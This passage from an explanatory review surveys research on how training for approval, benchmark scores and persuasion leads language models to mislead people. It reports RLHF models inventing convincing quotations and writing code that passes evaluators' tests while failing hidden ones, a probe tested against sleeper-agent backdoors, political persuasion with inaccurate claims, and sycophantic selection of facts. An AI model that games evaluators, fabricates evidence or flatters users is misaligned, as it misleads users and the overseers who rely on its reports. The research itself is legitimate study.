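| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, people who had the passage and only two options to choose from did worse than chance.

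The first two columns also indicate that RLHF gained approval almost entirely from wrong answers. A wrong verdict is either an accepted wrong answer or a rejected right one. If correctness stays constant, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted therefore rises by half the sum of the increases in approval and in wrong verdicts. In programming, this comes to about 14 points, the whole rise in approval. With the general reward, it is 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the task-specific reward, accepted wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while accepted right answers fell by 4.8.

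Several checks support this result. The researchers calculated false accepts only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain it either. People also didn't try less hard after training. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests.

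The most informative check was to train the same models on true correctness. Accuracy improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with training on approval. On the reading task, the model trained on correctness often gave unconvincing explanations, because nothing in its training rewarded explanations, and people tended to say they were unsure. Errors became more persuasive because wrong answers could also earn the reward, not because of reinforcement learning alone.

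### How errors passed inspection

On the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence invented after RLHF was more convincing. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access (free-to-read) journals. Before RLHF, the model supported the wrong answer with general remarks about publishers saving money. After RLHF, it supported the same answer with made-up quotations full of figures, including a gain of $16 billion a year for the American economy. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

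The trained model also supported wrong answers with real but selectively chosen lines from the passage, which makes the error harder to catch by looking up the quotation. Its arguments were more consistent too. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the mistake. After training, the flaws were more often subtle, such as a faulty step from cause to effect.

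In programming, the trained model's incorrect programs often passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full test collection but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's program looked better because it passed all of the evaluator's tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full collection.

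The trained model's code was also harder to read. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled logic. People who could not follow the code had to rely on their tests, which the code was likely to pass. The code also contained fewer of the obvious hazards evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

None of this requires an intention to deceive. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended by the developers"). They also tried to detect it with a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code in response to a trigger. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance.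 One possible reason is that this model had no internal signal marking its errors as errors, so they would not be lies under the MASK benchmark's definition. Another is that the probe measured the wrong signal.

### How far the result carries

The study tested models with 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, on only two tasks. A larger model might make fewer errors, or errors that are even harder to find. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be greater.

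The time limits also matter. The reading passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or nearly 4,000 words, which most people cannot read in three minutes. With an hour, the evaluators might have caught many of the invented quotations. But Wen and colleagues say companies often get their feedback from anonymous users who spend only around a minute on a comparison. The evaluators were also better than average, because the researchers had hired 45 readers and dropped 10 for low accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model.

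The programming result is less surprising than the reading result. We should expect a reward based on only two easy tests to produce programs that pass easy tests, but in the experiment the programs also passed tests that people made up themselves. The general reward on the reading task is stronger evidence for the wider concern, because it came from Chatbot Arena users' comparisons of replies to all kinds of prompts, which weren't designed for this task. The shopping advisers that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate satisfaction fit the same pattern.

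### Why hedges disappear

Training on approval can also make errors harder to spot by removing hedges, since human raters seem to prefer answers without them. *Relying on the Unreliable* analyses four collections of preference data that developers had used to train a public reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. When raters compared a hedged text directly with a plain one, they preferred the hedged text 9% less often.

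This bias is small, but strong optimisation can turn it into a large change in behaviour. If it means that hedged texts win about 45.5% of these comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives them a score only 0.18 lower. Yet by the formula that Shapira and colleagues apply to agreement, a model that hedged 30% of its replies before optimisation would hedge only 17% at β = 4.

However, raters preferred plain answers to emphatic ones, and phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts. This partly contradicts DeVilling's argument that raters reward confident assertion, since in these data they mostly penalised doubt. The difference matters little to readers, who tend to take a plain answer as a confident one.

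The public reward model strongly preferred plain openings to hedged ones. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Taken literally, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies that the plain one would win 99.7% of the time, far more often than in the human data. Some of that gap may be an artefact of the test, since a reply that breaks off after "I think it's" is unlike anything in the training data.

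The human comparisons have a different weakness. People and models tend to hedge when they know less, so the hedged texts may have been worse answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* does not separate the effect of hedging from that of answer quality, but *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) does so for reward models. The researchers attached either a high or a low confidence score to the same response and compared the rewards. Every reward model they tested was biased towards the high score, though some much more than others. Since the response was identical, its quality cannot explain the difference. The paper also reports that RLHF-trained models expressed too much confidence on all five datasets it examined, which included mathematics and science questions.

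Models' wording changes in the direction we would expect from these biases. When prompted to express their confidence, the GPT-3 base model and its instruction-tuned version used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version trained with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges. The change therefore seems to have come with RLHF, unlike most of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues measured in open models. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports the same reversal between the base and chat versions of Llama 2, but the chat version had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

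Another experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* suggests that unwarranted confidence does more lasting damage than unwarranted doubt. People played 50 rounds of a trivia game with a fictional assistant. In each round, they either relied on its answer or looked it up, then found out whether they had made the right choice. When the assistant hedged only its wrong answers, people chose correctly 97% of the time. In a second group, the assistant stated five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds, and people relied on those answers 73% of the time. In the later rounds its wording matched its accuracy again, but this group still chose correctly only 86% of the time. A third group, whose assistant had instead hedged five right answers, recovered to 98%. These results are tentative because each group had only 25 people.

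### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models make confident errors because the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing. This explanation does not involve human approval. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

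Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, then

- guessing earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p points on average;
- abstaining (declining to answer) earns 0.

Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Some answer must be right, so at least one has a probability above zero, and giving that answer beats abstaining. A model that guesses a thousand unknown birthdays at random will get two or three right on average, and so score higher than a model that answers "I don't know" each time.

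Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses AI judges with a ten-point scale, but abstaining may still score lower than giving a wrong answer. In a revised version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they point out that the scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors. They also note that AI judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as right, even in mathematics, so they can miss errors much as human raters do.

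Two OpenAI models show how much the grading matters. On the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, the results were:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Judged only by accuracy, o4-mini is better than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. But its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, so it gave roughly ten more wrong answers for each additional right one.

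### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points, while "I don't know" still scores zero. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only if

p > L / (1 + L).

To make a model answer only when it is more than t confident, set L / (1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t / (1 − t).

| Answer only above | Penalty for an error |
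| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula and the 2026 version both give 3. A test can also leave errors unpenalised and give a credit of t for abstaining. Answering then earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so the threshold is the same.

Even a very small penalty for wrong answers would change the ranking in the SimpleQA example. If each wrong answer loses L points, GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8L and o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8L, so GPT-5-mini leads once L exceeds about 0.08. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above about 8%, a standard that almost anyone would accept.

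In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how the choice of score affects a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and then checks whether the two answers are consistent. If they are not, it says "I don't know". The percentages of wrong answers below were found by subtracting the penalised score from accuracy:

| Model | Right, without → with the check | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 |
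| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check reduced errors for every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who wanted to lead an accuracy ranking would leave it out. The same check improved every score when each error carried a one-point penalty.

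The researchers also propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. All four models tended to abstain more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the check, so it would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. The researchers acknowledge that real users rarely state such a penalty, so good behaviour under an open rubric may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

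### What each explanation covers

A model can make errors without the influence of raters or benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained to predict text will produce some falsehoods even if everything in its training data is true. These errors arise with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, then under simplifying assumptions a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Researchers disagree about why later training leaves so many of these errors in place and why models state them so confidently.

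The guessing argument explains well why models answer when they should abstain, but it explains less well why they word those answers so confidently. In the formal proof, only a complete refusal to answer scores zero. "I'm not certain, but I think it's China" contains the right answer and would get full marks on a test that checks only the answer. Something else must therefore explain why models leave out hedges, and the bias in preference data and reward models is a likely cause.

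The argument also doesn't explain the results of Wen and colleagues. Their reading model always had to choose an answer, so training could not have rewarded it for guessing instead of abstaining. After training, it was wrong about as often as before, but its errors were more convincing. In that experiment, training that rewarded only correct answers misled people less. This does not make right-or-wrong rewards safe in general, since Damani and colleagues found that they often worsen calibration.

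The two mechanisms can also reinforce each other. The penalty formula assumes that the grader catches every error. Suppose instead that the grader accepts a share b of wrong answers as right, gives each of these a full point, and always recognises right answers. A guess is then worth making whenever

p > 1 − 1 / [(1 − b)(1 + L)].

With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, a perfect grader makes guessing worthwhile only above 75% confidence. If the grader misses 41.0% of errors, as the readers did before RLHF with the task-specific reward, the threshold falls to about 58%. After RLHF, the readers missed 65.1% of errors, which would lower the threshold to 28%. Once the grader misses three in four errors, guessing is always worthwhile.

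## Training for persuasion and the accuracy of what is said

Developers who train a model on approval usually want correct answers, even if they end up with convincing wrong ones. A political campaign or an advertiser may only want to change people's minds, and can then reward a model for doing so without checking whether its claims are true.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) measured how accuracy changes as models become more persuasive. Its three experiments recorded 76,977 participations by 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 at the start and again at the end. Between the ratings, most of them chatted for two to ten turns with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for the statement. The 707 statements were politically balanced.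 The average conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, about 40% of the immediate effect remained.

### How the models became more persuasive

The researchers tried eight prompts. The simplest told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others added a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or drawing out the person's views before arguing. The information prompt, which asked for many high-quality facts and evidence, was the most effective. It raised agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest prompt. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the person's views first both did worse than the simplest prompt. Personal details about the participant, such as age and party, added only about 0.4 points.

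The researchers also trained models to persuade. Supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made almost no difference (0.3 points, not statistically significant). They had more success with a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, it scored at least 12 candidate replies, and the one with the highest predicted change was used (best-of-N selection). This added 2.3 points to the baseline effect of 7.3 points for two open Llama models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to matter much.

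### What happened to accuracy

To check accuracy, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and another version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated the claims in 198 of the messages, and their average ratings correlated well with the automatic ones (0.84).

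The absolute figures need some caution because they depend on more than the model. GPT-4.5's claims, for example, were 70% accurate in the second experiment and 81% in the third. Comparisons within one experiment are safer, and most of them show accuracy falling as persuasion rises. Selection by the reward model made the Llama models' claims 2.2 percentage points less accurate. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, but an update can have this effect without being aimed at political persuasion.

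The information prompt had the largest effects. In the third experiment it changed each model as follows:

| Model | Persuasive effect, other prompts → information prompt | Extra claims per conversation | Change in share of accurate claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 8 | −5 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 14 | −10 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 18 | −16 points |
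| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 22 | −28 points |

The more claims the prompt added, the more accuracy fell. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the information prompt and 78% with the other prompts. It made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 without it. Taking 25 and 10 as round figures, the prompt added about eight accurate claims and seven inaccurate ones per conversation. Nearly half of the extra claims were therefore wrong, compared with about a fifth of those made without the prompt. The model may have run out of facts it could recall reliably and gone on to ones it recalled less reliably, or made claims up.

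The researchers also used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the AI model, prompt and training used in each. These conversations raised agreement by 15.9 points. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average conversation. Multiplying these averages gives about 6.8 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9. If the error rate had stayed at 16%, the larger number of claims alone would have raised the figure to 3.6. The 16% may be lower than the overall figure of 19% because this analysis left out part of the first experiment.

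### Do false claims persuade better than true ones?

Accuracy might fall because falsehoods persuade better, so selecting for persuasion also selects for falsehood. It might also fall because people find a larger number of claims more persuasive, and a model that makes more claims gets more wrong.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the first possibility by telling Llama 3.1 405B, the larger of their Llama models, to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Persuasion was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that fabrication does not aid persuasion, because the instruction barely increased the model's false claims. The ordinary information prompt reduced GPT-4o's accuracy six times as much without asking for any fabrication.

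The researchers also compared all their experimental conditions, using a regression of the form

opinion change = a + b × (all claims) + c × (false claims).

Here each true claim is associated with b points of opinion change and each false one with b + c. If falsehoods persuaded better than true claims, c would be positive. It was negative in every experiment:

| Conversations | Per true claim (b) | Per false claim (b + c) |
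| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, first conversation | +1.21 | −2.24 |
| Experiment 1, second conversation | +0.43 | +0.23 |
| Experiment 2 | +0.49 | +0.14 |
| Experiment 3 | +0.31 | +0.01 |

The difference between true and false claims is statistically significant only in the first and last rows. The first row is not a reliable measure of the effect of accuracy, because its conversations included models with as few as half a billion parameters. Most of those models' claims were wrong, and the models probably argued badly in other ways too. The same problem affects the other rows to some extent, because a condition that produces more errors may also produce weaker arguments. To separate the effect of accuracy from that of argument quality, researchers would need to give people the same conversation with either true or false claims in it.

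A persuader may not need to make false statements. Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics, describes a sender who decides in advance what information to reveal and a receiver who knows how the sender decides. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to train models. A small Llama model wrote messages to a second language model and received a reward when the second model's final position moved towards the side the Llama model was arguing for, regardless of which side was right. The Llama model became significantly more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to other types of audience model.

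The theory also limits how far a rational audience can be moved. Whatever the sender does, the receiver's average belief afterwards must equal the belief they started with:

E[belief after the message] = belief before it.

Suppose a listener gives a claim a 30% chance of being true. The sender picks a test that always supports a true claim but supports a false one in three cases out of seven, and reports the result honestly. A favourable result raises the listener's belief to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 50%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to zero. Favourable results occur 60% of the time, so the listener's average belief is still 30%.

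In the political experiments, average agreement instead rose by 9.4 points in the direction the researchers had assigned. Agreement with a policy is not a probability, and some statements may have deserved more support than people first gave them. Still, some of the rise probably occurred because people did not fully take into account that the model would have argued for the statement whatever the evidence.

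### AI against expert persuaders

If persuasion depends on the number of claims, AI should have an advantage over people, who write slowly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the two in four experiments with 18,978 conversations, using newer models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first three experiments, the models used the information prompt to argue for one of ten statements about UK policy. Participants chatted by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

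The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters chose the statements, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
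| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. It did not significantly improve their results. (AI's advantage over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within the second experiment. The equivalent figure before coaching is 6.0 points.)

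In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The political effects had also mostly faded after five to ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

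AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. To see whether this mattered, the researchers limited some of the models to about the debaters' length and speed. Factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and persuasion fell by 4.2 points, to the same level as the coached debaters. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers randomly assigned people to the faster or slower AI. But the limits also made the messages shorter and slower, so the change in claims may not explain the entire drop. If it does, each of the 25 missing claims accounted for about 0.17 points on average.

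### Whether listeners noticed the errors

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If only accurate claims had persuaded people, their number should have predicted persuasion at least as well as the total. This gap may not mean much, however, because there were only 13 groups and the two counts are closely related.

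Participants seem to have been nearly unable to spot the errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

The 2025 regressions suggest that false claims persuade less than true ones, while the 2026 results suggest that the two persuade about equally. The 2026 comparison used stronger models, whose errors may have been more plausible. Neither study suggests that false claims persuade better than true ones, so the most likely explanation for the loss of accuracy is that pressure to persuade leads models to make more claims, and more of those claims are wrong.

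On this reading, a model can be honest without becoming less persuasive if it can find enough true claims. The 500 most persuasive conversations contained an average of 6.8 false claims each. Replacing these with true ones would add about two points of opinion change according to the regression for the third experiment, or nothing if true and false claims are equally persuasive. But someone has to find and check the true claims, and an operator who cares only about persuasion has little reason to pay for that if the audience can't tell true claims from false ones.

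### What this says about careful-sounding errors

These experiments varied the models, prompts, training and amount of information, but not how carefully the models worded their claims. They support part of the credibility argument by showing that false claims can become more convincing when surrounded by facts and figures. They also show a case where accuracy falls instead of rising to offset this effect. But they do not show whether hedging some claims makes the remaining false ones more believable.

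The quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested that AI's persuasive advantage came from greater conviction. But in the 2026 study's analysis of wording, AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage. The models mostly seem to have stated their claims plainly, which readers still tend to take as confidence.

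The researchers do not know why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a person finds convincing. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Only this last explanation closely resembles the concern about careful-sounding answers, because the claims would then persuade through their appearance rather than their content. Researchers could test this explanation by adding claims that are true but irrelevant to the statement. If these also persuaded people, the appearance of evidence would explain part of the effect.

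Hedges make people doubt the claims they are attached to, so training a model on immediate opinion change would probably remove them, much as training on approval does. If an operator instead rewarded opinion change over many conversations, a few well-placed hedges might increase the reward by making the model seem honest. Neither study trained models in this way.

### Using the same methods to correct false beliefs

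Persuasive AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite a study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), which included a follow-up after two months, in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This counts against the view that people who hold such beliefs ignore evidence. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and co-workers in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Conversation with AI can therefore make people's beliefs more or less accurate, depending on which side the model argues for.

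Whether a persuasive model leaves people better informed also depends on what they would have heard otherwise. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less so. An AI that is right 80% of the time may inform people better than a misleading leaflet, but perhaps not better than a good newspaper article.

Accuracy can also improve without any loss of persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised the share of the Llama models' claims that were accurate by 4.9 percentage points and hardly changed how persuasive the models were. The researchers had chosen those conversations for how much they changed people's opinions, not for their accuracy. Many came from stronger models than the smaller Llama, so it may have learned to imitate better-informed arguments. Selecting replies with the reward model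 lowered accuracy, although both methods used training conversations from the same experiments.

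## How true statements can mislead when they are chosen to agree

A chatbot can mislead people without stating anything false if it picks its facts to suit what they already believe. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model this mathematically. Their chatbot supports whatever view the user has just stated, whereas a political persuader argues for a side of its own.

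### One round of conversation

The user in the model is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulations they are safe, and she starts out giving this a 50% chance. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states a view, at random but in proportion to her beliefs. If she gives "safe" a 70% chance, she says "safe" 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts about the question. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5. One might be a study that finds no link between vaccines and autism, and the other a report of a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot.
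3. The chatbot picks one fact to report.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

What happens in step 3 depends on the kind of chatbot:

- An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
- A fabricating chatbot reports whatever best supports the view the user has just stated, even if it has to invent it.
- A truthful but selective chatbot also looks for support, but reports only true facts. If both facts go against the user's view, it has to report one of them.

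If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the selective chatbot mentions the allergic reaction, while the fabricating one might falsely claim that the study found a link. Each chatbot favours the user's view in a fraction π of rounds, called the sycophancy rate, and responds impartially in the rest.

### How selection tips the user's belief

Suppose first that the user is naive, meaning she thinks the chatbot is impartial. A fact that points to "dangerous" is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each such report therefore multiplies her odds on "dangerous" by 1.5, and each report for "safe" divides them by 1.5. To be 99% confident in the falsehood, she needs odds of 99 to 1, which takes 12 more reports for it than against it (1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² about 130).

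An impartial chatbot supports the falsehood in 40% of rounds. If the user voices the false view, a selective chatbot can support it unless both facts point to the truth, which gives 1 − 0.6² = 64%. If she voices the true view, it reports a fact for the falsehood only when it has nothing else, in 0.4² = 16% of rounds. With a chatbot that always selects, and a user who gives the falsehood a probability p, the share of reports that favour the falsehood is

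0.64p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p.

At p = 50% this comes to 40%, the same as for an impartial chatbot. It passes one half when p is about 71%. Below that point her belief tends to return to the truth, and above it tends to drift further towards the falsehood. Three unlucky reports in a row take her from 50% to 77%, past the tipping point.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on where she starts. The chances below follow from the paper's parameters rather than its simulations, and assume that the conversation can go on indefinitely:

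| Starting belief in the falsehood | Reaches 99% with an impartial chatbot | Reaches 99% with a chatbot that always selects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 23% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 15% |
| 77% | 3% | 57% |

The selective chatbot is about as safe as the impartial one for someone who starts out fairly sure of the truth, because it mostly looks for facts that support her true belief. The danger is greatest for people who are undecided or already lean towards a false belief.

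A lower sycophancy rate raises the tipping point. If the chatbot selects true statements to agree with the user in half of all rounds, the user has to be 92% sure of the falsehood before the reports favour it on average. Below a rate of about 42%, there is no tipping point. A fabricating chatbot is more dangerous because its tipping point is 60% at the same half-of-rounds rate, and disappears only below a rate of about 17%.

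Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. When the chatbot always fabricated, half of the naive users reached that threshold, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. Such a chatbot gives users no information about the truth, so they end up certain of one answer or the other, depending on the view they happened to voice first.

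The researchers also tested a chatbot that invents facts at random, whatever the user says. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every sycophancy rate. When it always invents facts, the user's belief follows a random walk and reaches the 99% mark within 100 rounds about 23% of the time. The sycophantic chatbot's rate is 50%, and the difference comes from its agreement with the user.

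The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* reports that the spiral rate rose much more gradually with the selective chatbot. The rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline when the chatbot chose true statements to agree with the user in only one round in ten, but with 10,000 conversations per setting, even a small difference is statistically significant.

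### Why knowing about it helps but does not fully protect

Now suppose the user knows that the chatbot always picks a fact that agrees with her if it has one. If she says "dangerous" and it agrees, this is weak evidence. The chatbot would have a fact that agrees with her in 84% of rounds if vaccines are dangerous, but also in 64% if they are safe, so she should multiply her odds of "dangerous" by only 1.31. If it contradicts her, both facts must have supported "safe", and she should multiply her odds of "safe" by 2.25. With these corrections, her belief moves towards the truth on average, even in rounds where she voices the false view.

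The informed users in the simulations know how the chatbot chooses its reports, but have to work out from the conversation how often it is sycophantic. Knowing how it chooses helped them a great deal. PPC Land notes that the vertical axis of the chart for informed users runs only to 1.5%, compared with 60% on the chart for naive users.

Informed users were still at some risk. With a fabricating chatbot, they spiralled significantly more often than the baseline at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%. At higher rates they detected the problem and stopped relying much on the reports, which left them about 50% confident, convinced of neither the false claim nor the true one. With a selective chatbot, they spiralled more often than the baseline at sycophancy rates of 20% and above, and they were more at risk than with a fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection among true facts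 is harder to detect. The selected facts also still carry some information, so the user is right to give them some weight, but will sometimes be unlucky.

Even a user who reasons perfectly can be misled by bad luck. If an informed user starts at 50%, her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. The risk can exceed 1 in 99 at some of those rates only if it is lower than that at others. The title's claim about ideal Bayesians is therefore alarming mainly for the naive user. She is ideal only in a narrow sense, since she never questions her assumption that the chatbot is impartial, however often it agrees with her.

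Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to the judge in a well-known example from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A prosecutor wants convictions, and the judge convicts anyone she thinks is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor's investigation works like the test that moved a listener's belief from 30% to 50%. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this but still convicts all 60. She decides 70 cases correctly, no more than if she had acquitted everyone.

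The judge's beliefs are correct on average, but the prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as a thorough investigation would produce. Similarly, an informed user can interpret every report correctly and still occasionally become 99% confident in something false.

The comparison is imperfect because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot hide a known result, whereas a selective chatbot can. But *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender who runs several tests in private and discloses only a favourable result can achieve the same outcome. For example, the prosecutor could run two tests that each incriminate an innocent defendant 24% of the time, and report only one that does. At least one test will incriminate an innocent defendant in about three cases out of seven. A bigger difference is that the prosecutor always wants a conviction, whereas the chatbot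 also supports the truth whenever the user states it.

The simulated user knows exactly how much to discount an agreeable report. People can't learn that from a warning banner, so real warnings may help them less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a pre-registered experiment in which 2,610 people saw either no label or a permanent banner above the chat. The banner said that they were talking to an AI, that it might be sycophantic, or that its sycophancy could also affect their relationships and well-being. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot and made them less dependent on it, but did not reduce its influence on them.

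### A test with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a chatbot that generates examples as if the user's stated hypothesis were true. The user takes these examples for independent evidence. If d₀ is the evidence she started with and d₁ is the chatbot's example, they prove that

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

for every hypothesis h. Averaged over many users, belief in h stays where it was, whether h is true or false. Individual users become more and more certain. Suppose 1,000 people each start out 70% sure of A, and 30% sure of its only rival, and state views in proportion to their current beliefs. In the long run about 700 will be certain of A and 300 certain of the rival, whichever is true. Impartial evidence would lead nearly all of them to the truth.

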